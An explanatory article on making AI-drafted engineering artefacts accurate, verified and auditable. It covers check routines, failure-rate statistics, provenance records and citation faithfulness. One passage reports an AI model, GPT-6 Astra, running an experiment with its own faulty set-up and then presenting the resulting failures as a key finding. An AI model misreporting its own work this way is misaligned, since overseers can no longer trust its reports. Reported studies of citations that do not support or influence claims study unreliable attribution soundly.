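# Auditable and verifiable AI outputs in safety-critical engineering

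## What does it mean for an engineering output to be accurate, verified and auditable?

Safety-critical engineering covers the design and analysis of things whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft, reactors, bridges and offshore platforms. Engineers in these fields produce calculations, geometry files, programs and safety documents that other people rely on to build, operate or license something. A piece of engineering work that others rely on in this way is an *artefact*.

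Engineers now use AI to draft artefacts such as analysis scripts, technical documentation and parametric CAD programs (code that generates a shape from a set of dimensions), according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026). Tan starts from the premise that producing an artefact does not settle whether it should be accepted. Acceptance also needs a stated requirement, a way to check the artefact against it, a rule for accepting the artefact, and a plan for when the evidence falls short. Engineers had developed most of these practices for work written by people long before they used AI.

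### How engineers accept each other's work

The usual routine is called "do, check, approve". One engineer does the calculation, another who had no part in it checks it, and a person with the authority to release it approves it. The organization keeps the record, typically for as long as the plant or aircraft stays in service.

American nuclear regulation spells out the checking step. Lara, Tifft and colleagues, in *Design Control*, a guide for inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reprint the rule: the check must fall to "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", though they may work for the same organization. They can review the design, test a prototype under the most adverse conditions, or redo the calculation by another method, for instance by hand to check a computer code. How deep they go depends on the item's importance to safety, its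 complexity and its likeness to proven designs. The industry standard behind the guide excludes cursory reviews by a supervisor. (In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed letting plant operators opt for a different quality-assurance framework.)

A checker can only check what is on the page, so the standard calls for the purpose, method, assumptions, inputs, references and units to be set out in enough detail for a technically qualified person to follow and verify the analysis. The Hanford Vit Plant, a facility in Washington State for turning radioactive waste into glass, has a similar rule for its suppliers and adds that the reader must be able to do this "without recourse to the originator". This requirement matters more when the originator is an AI system, because a human author can sometimes remember why she chose a load case, while a chatbot asked a year later generates a new explanation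 that may not match the original reason.

As one of the design checks in a procedure from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), the person who verified the calculations also signs the drawings, so that the workshop builds the design that was checked. How much an engineer's signature or seal proves about the underlying work is a separate question.

### AI that does the work, and AI inside the product

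A large language model is a program trained to predict how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), a study from Chalmers University of Technology and the Swedish engine-component maker GKN Aerospace, describes for mechanical engineers how such a model generates text. At each step, the model processes its whole context window, which contains the instructions, the user's message and everything generated so far, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A sampling rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until a stop token is picked. Sampling is one of the reasons the same question can get different answers.

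Under the definition the study adopts, an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model generates the name of a tool and its inputs, the surrounding software executes the call, and the result goes into the context window for the next step. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues show the effect of tools with an example about the yield strength of a titanium alloy at 400 °C. Without tools, the model gives about 880 MPa, which is the room-temperature value. With a materials database to query, it gives 620 MPa. The second answer is better, and it can also be traced because the call records the database, alloy, temperature and unit, while the first answer has no source to check.

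This section concerns AI that produces engineering work, rather than AI built into the finished product, which much of aviation's AI guidance addresses. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) deals with built-in components such as a vehicle's vision system, which learns from example images and then classifies what it encounters on the road. Engineers struggle to specify such a component precisely, its error rate never reaches zero, and it acts in service before anyone could review the decision. A calculation, by contrast, doesn't change while someone checks it, so a checker can spend a week on it, and the check works the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. A flight-control program written by an AI belongs with the calculations, even though it ends up in the aircraft, because it is ordinary code that people can read, test and freeze.

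### One steel rod

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system about a steel hanger rod. The answer comes back that a round rod 20 mm in diameter, carrying 60 kN, is under a stress of 191 MPa, against a yield strength of 355 MPa (the stress at which the steel begins to stretch permanently). Stress is force over area:

σ = F / A = 60,000 N ÷ (π × 20² / 4 mm²) = 60,000 ÷ 314.2 ≈ 191 MPa

The arithmetic is right, and yield is 1.86 times the stress. An engineer who has to sign for the rod still knows rather little.

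*Accuracy* is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on some set of cases. A single calculation is either right or wrong, so the term describes the system that produced it. At GKN Aerospace, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues had an agent prepare loads for the stress analysis of a jet-engine structure and ran it ten times on the same case. All ten runs matched a reference result that a company expert had checked. By the formula the paper uses for its confidence levels, ten passes in ten runs support a success rate of at least 74% on that case, at 95% confidence, but they don't show how often the agent would succeed on other cases.

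*Verification* means showing that an artefact meets its stated requirements. Say the requirement is that stress must not exceed yield divided by 1.5, which gives 237 MPa. The rod passes, provided that 60 kN is the load the requirement refers to. (Lara and colleagues define the word more narrowly, as checking that information has carried over correctly from the source documents into the design-basis documents.)

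*Validation* means showing that the requirement, or the model behind the calculation, suits the real purpose. A limit on stress in a rod does not protect the beam the rod hangs from. In 1981 two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell and killed 113 people. The most probable cause, according to NIST's *Hyatt Regency Hotel Walkway Collapse, Missouri, 1981*, was too little capacity in the connections between the hanger rods and the box beams. A correct stress calculation for the rods alone would not have revealed this. The National Bureau of Standards investigation found that a change to the rod arrangement had left the walkways barely able to hold their own weight, and that even the original arrangement would have had only about 60% of the capacity expected under the city's building code.

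The 60 kN load also needs *provenance*, the record of which sources, tools, versions and people an output came from. Here, that record would include the load table, its revision and the load case. The GKN case shows why engineers care about this. The engine manufacturer's new load file used imperial units where the previous one had used SI, and a separate instruction called for multiplying all forces along one axis by 1.04. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues class both as silent errors, because a script that missed them would finish without warning. For the rod, either error would leave the division itself correct. Missing the 1.04 factor would be harmless, since applying it only raises the stress from 191 to 199 MPa. But if the "60" in the table meant 60 kips (thousands of pounds-force), the load would be 267 kN and the stress about 850 MPa, more than twice yield.

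*Traceability* means that people can follow links from a requirement to the artefacts and evidence that address it, and back again. The links back are useful when someone revises a load table, because engineers can then find every calculation that used the old one.

*Repeatability* means that the same set-up with the same input gives the same output again. *Reproducibility* is stricter and means that an independent party, working from the records, obtains the same result within a stated tolerance. Other fields use these words differently. The computing society ACM used to define "reproduced" and "replicated" the opposite way round from other sciences, and *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that it had swapped them. In ACM's current usage, a different team "reproduces" a computational result with the original authors' materials and "replicates" it with materials developed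 independently. The nuclear engineer's alternate hand calculation is closer to replication, and it can catch a fault in the original method that a faithful rerun would repeat.

*Auditability*, which draws on most of these, means that a person who was not involved can reconstruct from records how an output was made, checked and accepted. For the rod, that person needs the source of the load and proof that it was current, the formula, the version of the tool that did the arithmetic, the name of the checker and what the checker compared the result with. A chat reply of only "191 MPa, acceptable" includes none of this information.

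### Right without a record, wrong with one

The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed on August 1, 2007, killing 13 people. The failure involved its gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the members of a truss. *Adequacy of the U10 & L11 Gusset Plate Designs* (Holt and Hartmann, 2008) reviewed the designer's calculations from the 1960s and found none for the main trusses' gusset plates, which made the original work "impossible to check". Holt and Hartmann therefore reconstructed the calculations using the method the same firm had applied to the bridge's floor trusses. The average shear stress was 1.81 times the allowable value at joint U10, where investigators had found an early failure, and 2.07 times the allowable value at L11.

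Their results for the other joints get less attention. Of the fourteen plate designs they assessed, eleven were under the allowable stress on every measure they computed. Those plates were adequate by the rules of their day, but the design file held no calculation to show it, so the designs were accurate without being auditable. For forty years, nobody could have used the file to tell the eleven sound plates from the three doubtful ones without doing the work again.

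Repeatability does not protect against error either. Sleipner A, an offshore concrete platform, was lost in 1991 at a cost of about $700 million. Its designers had used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into a mesh of small pieces and solves for the forces in each. According to an account drawn from a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, the analysis underestimated the shear stresses at a critical joint between the platform's cells by 47%, and some walls were too thin as a result. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) also cites a simultaneous error in how the reinforcement was detailed. Rerunning the same model in the same program would have returned the same low stresses. Tan separates the question of whether a solver correctly solves the equations it receives from the question of whether the mesh and the idealization suit the engineering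 problem. In Tan's own trial, an analysis of a wing spar, the computed stresses looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence that a finer mesh would leave them unchanged, so the stress criteria did not pass and went to an engineer for judgement.

An auditable output can still be wrong, but its records make the error easier for somebody else to find. For example, the rod calculation could have a complete file (load table revision B, software version, checker's name, date and approval) but use an outdated load because revision C, issued the month before, had raised it to 120 kN. At that load the stress is 382 MPa and the rod yields, even though everyone followed the routine and signed. As Tan puts it, human authority over a release does not imply that the human was correct. Because the file identifies revision B, anyone who looks up the current revision will find the mistake in minutes.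 The same mistake would be invisible in the bare chat reply.

### Who needs which property

The checker works before release and needs provenance most, because a check that takes the 60 kN on trust only confirms the division.

Regulators rarely redo calculations. They check a sample and depend on traceability to know which calculations should exist. This approach failed badly on the I-35W bridge. *Design Error*, Epperson's presentation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reported that state and federal reviewers had checked only major items, had relied on the design firm's own quality assurance, and had not noticed that some computations were missing. The firm's quality assurance had missed this too. A list linking each structural part to its calculations would have shown which calculations were missing.

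By the time accident investigators examine a calculation, its originator may be long gone. Epperson's team reviewed 3,000 documents, about 10,000 pages, and still had to reach its conclusion by elimination. The gusset plates matched the final drawings, so fabrication was not at fault. Their thickness had not changed since the earliest design, which ruled out a drafting error. The firm had done full gusset calculations for another bridge and for this bridge's floor trusses, so it knew how to do them. The team concluded that the firm had never properly done the calculations for the main trusses. Without a log, an AI-drafted calculation would be harder to investigate, because the model that produced it may no longer be in service. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues therefore ask for fixed and recorded versions of the model, the prompt and the tools, and for a link from every artefact to the step that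 generated it.

A court is more concerned with who accepted the figure, what evidence they had at the time, and whether a competent engineer would also have accepted it. It therefore needs the approval record as much as the calculation.

The engineer who modifies the design decades later may depend on the record more than anyone. The NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* attributes the failure to the underdesigned gusset plates under a combination of loads, including substantial weight added by earlier modifications. Officials also commonly left gusset plates out of calculations of how much load a bridge can carry. An engineer in 2046 may want to hang another 30 kN from the steel rod. The stress would rise to 286 MPa, which is below yield but above the 237 MPa limit. If the file gives only the original stress of 191 MPa and the yield strength of 355 MPa, that engineer can't know there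 was a limit.

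## Why is a high accuracy score not enough?

Developers usually compare AI models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A high score is evidence of how a model behaves on average across a test set, but an engineer deciding whether to accept a stress report has to judge one document with its own loads, tables and units.

### Two wrong values, somewhere

Suppose an AI system drafts a stress report containing 400 values, each of them right with probability 0.995, and suppose the errors are independent of one another. The expected number of wrong values is 400 × 0.005 = 2. The chance that all 400 are right is

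0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

So a system that scores 99.5% makes at least one error in about seven out of eight reports. For a report to have a 95% chance of being entirely correct, the system could make only about one error in 7,800 values.

The score also doesn't identify which values are wrong. If exactly two of a report's 400 values are wrong and a reviewer checks 40 at random, the reviewer will miss both errors about 81% of the time.

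Errors in engineering documents are often not independent, because they tend to share causes. Suppose instead that a report's values come from 20 tables of 20 values each, and that misreading a table makes all 20 of its values wrong. With a 0.5% chance of misreading each table, accuracy is still 99.5% and the expected number of errors is still two. But about 90% of reports have no errors, and most of the rest have 20. A reviewer would need to check these reports quite differently from those of a system with independent errors, even though both systems have the same accuracy.

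An average accuracy score also gives a wrong page reference the same weight as a wrong load. According to the National Academies committee, training can add to this problem because learning algorithms usually minimize the average error over all the training data, so they tend to give up performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. In structural work, a rare load case may determine how thick a part must be. The committee suggests setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm.

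Scores that combine many benchmarks can hide weaknesses in the same way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that on one such index, published by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A firm that used the overall score to choose a model for writing analysis scripts would have picked the weaker one for that job.

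### How much a run of clean tests can prove

If a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After seeing such a run, one can ask how large p could be before the run would have been a surprise. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves

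p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred failure-free trials therefore support a rate below 1%. The approximation is rough when n is small. For the ten failure-free runs at GKN Aerospace, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. To show with the same confidence that the system drafting the stress report makes fewer than one error per 7,800 values, somebody would have to check about 23,400 values and find no errors.

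Safety engineers often need much lower rates. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the most frequently quoted requirement is the civil transport aircraft limit of less than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours of operation. The rule of three applies to hours as well as trials, so demonstrating this rate would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 342,000 years for one unit or 342 years for a thousand units running side by side. The requirement is not excessive, because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a critical system that just meets it still has roughly a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

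Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center used an even stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a single failure with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

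They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from six programs. For one program, it predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across all six, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test records from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because testers find the frequent faults early, so later fixes remove rarer ones.

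Redundancy is the other way around the limits of testing. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, then two or more fail together only about three times in 10¹². At one execution per second, that comes to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, a rate that no feasible test could have shown directly. Without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anything up to about 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence allows. A plausible reason, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes on the same ones. An experiment can expose this kind of dependence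 when it is common, but can't rule it out at the 10⁻⁹ level because coincident failures that rare would take too long to observe.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. Someone who has no prior opinion of a system and sees it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. A billion failure-free hours therefore give a 50:50 chance of a billion more. A good development method's track record doesn't add much confidence. If a method has produced n successes in n projects, the corresponding formula gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, so after ten successes there is still a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Combining the two kinds of evidence improves the estimate, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

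These targets are for equipment in operation, and a drafted calculation doesn't run ten times a second for thirty years. Butler and Finelli also consider systems that act rarely. In their formula, the expected test time falls as the number of uses falls, so a system that acts once a month needs only 16 days of testing if each test case takes a tenth of a second. But testers would run nearly 14 million cases in those 16 days, and somebody has to determine whether each answer is right. At an hour of an engineer's time per case, that would take almost 7,000 working years. Engineers can avoid this work only where a program can judge the answers, and there the same program could check the real job directly.

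Statistical testing is still useful. Littlewood and Strigini considered reliability predictions accurate in many cases where the goal was modest. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, even though the standard also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way. A few thousand well-chosen test cases can show whether an AI drafting tool is bad or decent, but they can't show that its next report needs no checking.

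### When the test is not the job

This arithmetic assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the cases the system will handle in use. Littlewood and Strigini insist on this condition even for ordinary software, and add that nobody at the time knew how to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

A high accuracy score predicts how well a system will perform in use only if the test cases resemble the real ones, and machine learning makes that condition harder to meet. A National Academies committee gives the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on data from a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients. In another example, a system that appeared to distinguish bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. Such a system can score well as long as the test photographs have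 the same snowy backgrounds. The committee also found that developers can't check before deployment whether their data cover all the ways real cases will vary.

Much engineering has no population to sample. A firm designs a particular bridge once, and if it cites earlier bridges as evidence, it has to argue that they are similar in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software projects. They ask whether, and how closely, building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire system. Sampling makes sense for engineering work that repeats, such as sizing hundreds of bolted joints by one method. Tan limits calibrated statistical acceptance to recurring work of this sort, with a fixed AI configuration and trusted reference answers.

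In autumn 2026 Epoch AI measured how far benchmark standing carries over to its own workplace. It gave six models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes the October round, in which the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

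GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. A stress analysis with a misplaced support can also produce a striking result that comes from an error in the set-up, and a reviewer who sees only the conclusion can't detect the error.

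The November round covered newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two have roughly equal scores on the index, but on the work tasks Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

These figures come from office and research work at a single organization, so they don't transfer to stress reports, but the reasons Hong and colleagues give for the gap probably do. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often calibrate them against earlier AI models rather than people, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October and graded one as verified and three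 as flawed, but lacked the information to judge four others. The New Lines Institute (2026), in a policy report on safety-critical uses of machine learning, lists unstable benchmark scores and difficulty transferring to reality among the sources of unreliability in language models.

### A new version starts from zero

Epoch's two rounds appeared about three weeks apart, and in that time newer versions of both October leaders had come out. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new version scored 17 points higher than its predecessor, while OpenAI's did not improve. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the October scores.

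In the rule of three, n counts trials of one unchanged system. If a firm checks 23,400 values from one model and then upgrades it, those checks don't count toward n for the new model. The same applies if the firm rewrites the prompt or connects a different database, because, as Tan notes, a statistical guarantee holds only for the configuration that produced the data.

New versions may be better on average, but an upgrade can still introduce an error in the one kind of calculation a firm depends on, so the old bound may not err on the safe side. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even an ordinary bug fix, if it is bad, can do unlimited damage to reliability. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. According to the National Academies committee, existing safety rules in most sectors similarly require the manufacturer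 or operator to control versions, and to test and recertify the system when it changes.

### Two professions with different habits

George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said in the Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* that people in machine learning may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97%, while in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹".

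A National Academies committee concluded that today's learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, because their statistical basis gives rare events too little weight and does not guarantee performance in every condition they may encounter. Engineers test a conventional component against a functional specification. For a learned component, the training examples take the place of the specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Machine-learning developers have also tended to assume that future cases will resemble past ones and to judge a system by its average performance, while safety engineers start with the hazards and want to know how the system performs in each situation that could hurt someone, however unusual. The committee also wants a separate verification team to specify and collect its own test data, for much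 the same reason that someone other than the designer checks a design.

This diagnosis only partly applies to AI that drafts engineering work. A language model also learned from examples, and nobody has a functional specification for it that covers "writes correct stress reports". But the report it drafts can have a written requirement, and a checker can test the report against it.

### Human engineers have no proven error rate either

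Nobody has shown that human engineers, or the software already in aircraft, achieve an error rate of 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation industry's guidance on airborne software, which set no numerical limits on software errors because the available methods for estimating them did not inspire enough confidence. Certification relied instead on good practice and documentation, which they thought fell far short of the assurance needed. Still, rejecting AI drafts merely because no test has proved them to 10⁻⁹ applies a standard that no human-written calculation has met.

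The process for human engineering work assumes that people make mistakes, and design margins are part of that process. Engineers can make a structure stronger than its expected load requires, and because structures mostly respond smoothly to load, the extra strength also absorbs small calculation errors. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this works poorly for software, which fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much of some measurable stress. A margin can absorb some AI drafting errors but not others. A margin of 1.5 easily covers the 4% load factor from the GKN case, but if someone reads kips as kilonewtons, the true load is more than four times the assumed one and exceeds the margin.

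Independent checking is another part. Suppose a checker catches nine errors in ten. For the 400-value report, again with independent errors, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Accuracy per value | Expected errors, unchecked | Chance of a clean report, unchecked | Expected errors, checked | Chance of a clean report, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 2% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.5% | 2 | 13% | 0.2 | 82% |
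| 99.95% | 0.2 | 82% | 0.02 | 98% |

Accuracy still matters. Cutting drafting errors tenfold also cuts the errors that survive the check tenfold. In this table, a drafter that makes a tenth as many errors does exactly as well without a checker as the ordinary drafter does with one, which might suggest that a firm could buy a better model and skip the check.

The firm can't establish that the better model achieves 99.95% accuracy on this job and in this version. A check, however, produces evidence about the report itself. If a second engineer recalculates a stress by another method and gets the same answer, the firm has a reason to believe that number, whatever the drafter's average accuracy. The nine-in-ten figure is no better proved than the accuracy figure, though, and the Knight and Leveson experiment is a warning that the drafter and the checker may both get the same hard item wrong.

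Traceable reasoning makes checking more effective. A checker who can see that thirty values came from one load table can confirm the table's revision and units once, which catches the kind of clustered error that spot checks tend to miss. The checker can't do this with a bare list of 400 answers, even if 399 of them are right.

British guidelines for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however reliable its developers believed it to be. If a plant needed greater reliability, it had to add separate safety mechanisms. A firm could treat AI drafts the same way. If its tests cover 3,000 values without an error, it can claim an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. It should then plan its checks as if a 400-value report could contain 0.4 errors on average, even if the vendor advertises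 a much lower rate.

For low-stakes work, accuracy alone can be enough. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Hong and colleagues report that the organization now partly automates that step. That success rate is good enough for a chart that a colleague can check and redo in minutes. But a wrong value in a stress report can look just like a right one, and it may go unnoticed until the part is in service.

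## Can anyone tell where an AI-generated statement came from?

A reviewer who doubts a value in a stress report has to find out where it came from. Computer scientists have a standard way to record that, a data model called PROV from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV-DM*, edited by Moreau and Missier (2013), defines the model and became a formal W3C Recommendation in April of that year.

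### The chain behind one number

PROV describes a history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a physical or digital thing, such as a load table or a stress value. An activity, such as a calculation, happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity.

*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the model using the example of a newspaper chart that a blogger suspects is wrong. She uses the record to trace the chart back to the activity that created it, the regional figures it was based on, and the government dataset those figures came from. She also finds out who made the chart and which company he was working for.

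A record for the steel hanger rod's stress of 191 MPa could look like this, with the arrows pointing back in time:

```
191 MPa (entity)
  wasGeneratedBy -> stress calculation, 14 March (activity)
      used -> load of 60 kN (entity)
          wasDerivedFrom -> load table, revision B (entity)
      used -> diameter of 20 mm (entity)
          wasDerivedFrom -> rod drawing, issue 3 (entity)
      wasAssociatedWith -> calculation script, version 2.1 (agent)
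      wasAssociatedWith -> design engineer (agent)
          actedOnBehalfOf -> design firm (agent)
```

In PROV, every revision is a new entity. When somebody issues revision C of the load table, the record for the 191 MPa stress still points to revision B, so a search for everything derived from revision B will find it.

PROV predates today's language models, and *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to cover them. Each call to a model is recorded as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response. If an agent's tool relies on that response, the record links the two. Souza and colleagues applied this to a workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an AI agent chooses control settings for a metal 3D printer layer by layer. Each decision affects the next, so an early mistake can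 spread through the part. The record lets someone trace a bad layer back to the prompt and data behind it. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was not finished. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, proposes also recording how software prepared the input, any confidence estimate, and the rule that turned the model's output into an action.

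In these records, "used" only means that the software put a text into the language model's context window. The word means more in the rod calculation, where the script divides the load by an area and can't calculate the stress without the diameter. If the prompt contained twenty passages from eight documents, the record lists all twenty, but the 60 kN may have come from one of them, from a mixture, or from the model's training.

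### What a citation is

Systems that draft documents from a library usually rely on *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software first splits the documents into chunks of a few hundred words. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks about similar things get similar lists. The software converts each request in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest lists and adds them to the language model's context window. The model generates its answer from everything in that window, often with a reference number after each sentence.

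That reference number is generated text too, and the basic set-up has no step that compares the sentence with the passage.

A citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from web searches and then checked the citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the specific facts only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers allowed more searching by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though most links still worked and most pages were still on topic. A reader who checks only that a few links work and lead to the right subject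 therefore learns very little about whether the pages support the facts.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten commercial models and found that 30.6% distorted their source. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% by model. Most citations were either fully supported by the cited page or had no basis in it, and few fell in between.

An AI model did the grading in both studies. Seo and colleagues found that theirs agreed well with human annotators. Onweller and colleagues calibrated theirs on 50 to 100 hand-checked judgments and counted uncertain cases as failures, so their figures may somewhat overstate the failure rate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy was 78% to 94%. The rate depends on the task and the grader. Even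 if 94% carried over to engineering, a report with 400 cited values would have about 24 whose citations didn't support them.

Having another AI do the check doesn't easily solve this. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that, in a test on legal citations, frontier models accepted 40–63% of the citations whose source covered the right topic but made a different point.

An engineering firm would use its own controlled documents instead of the open web, which avoids dead links and personal blogs but not the other problems. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026) reports 38 answers out of 200 that a judge marked correct even though the retrieved material did not contain everything needed to verify them. These answers resemble the gusset plates on the I-35W bridge that were adequate but had no calculation on file.

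Firms can ask for verbatim quotes, which a simple program can check against the source. But a quote also has to establish the claim. For clinical answers, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) scored Claude Opus 5 at 37.1% with the quotes it had attached, and at 85.1% when a second model could add missing evidence from the sections Claude had read. Most of the evidence was apparently in those sections, but the system had failed to attach it.

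It also helps to have fewer steps between a source and the statement based on it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets taken from a single document had a mistake, compared with 62% of the summaries that merged all the documents from a search. Hirsch and colleagues then passed on the original snippets instead of rewritten notes and told the main agent to avoid uncited information. These two easy changes raised the share of claims with supporting citations by a modest 5%.

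### Cited, or used?

Even when the cited page supports a sentence, the model may have produced the sentence from its training and then attached a citation that happened to fit. Engineers should care about this, even if most readers reasonably don't, because documents change. If a model gives a titanium alloy's strength from its training and the firm's database agrees, the citation will look fine until somebody revises the database.

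In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answers came from the retrieved passages or from its memory. They picked a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the new answer contained the false value, the model had relied on the passages, and if it contained the original value, the model had relied on memory.

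Across six small open models, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases they could decide. Within one model family, the rate rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. The rate also depended on how implausible the false value was. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years.

The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, much as they did with answers from the passages. All of these citations for answers from memory pointed to passages that gave a different value, but a standard automatic test of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at detecting them.

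The percentages may not hold for larger commercial models, but any firm can use the same method by changing 60 kN to 75 kN in a test copy of the load table, rerunning the request and checking whether the draft changes too.

Citations can also move for trivial reasons. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a trial in which a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there. Across four sets of questions, citations moved in this way for between 2.9% and 14.8% of the model's cited claims. Three versions of the model that were trained further, with rewards for correct answers, did about the same.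 The researchers could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so they can rule out a large improvement.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, measure citation and influence separately. Their system retrieves ten documents and has a small model answer a question with at most two citations. It then removes each document in turn and generates the answer again. The influence of document *i* is

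φᵢ = 0.8 Δaᵢ + 0.2 Δcᵢ

Δa is one minus the overlap between the words of the old and new answers, and Δc is the same measure for the citations. A score of 0 means removing the document changed nothing, and a score of 1 means the new answer shares no words or citations with the old one.

In their worked example, the model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the two right documents, so the answer would have passed an audit of its citations. Yet one of those two documents fell below the threshold for influence, while seven of the eight uncited ones reached it.

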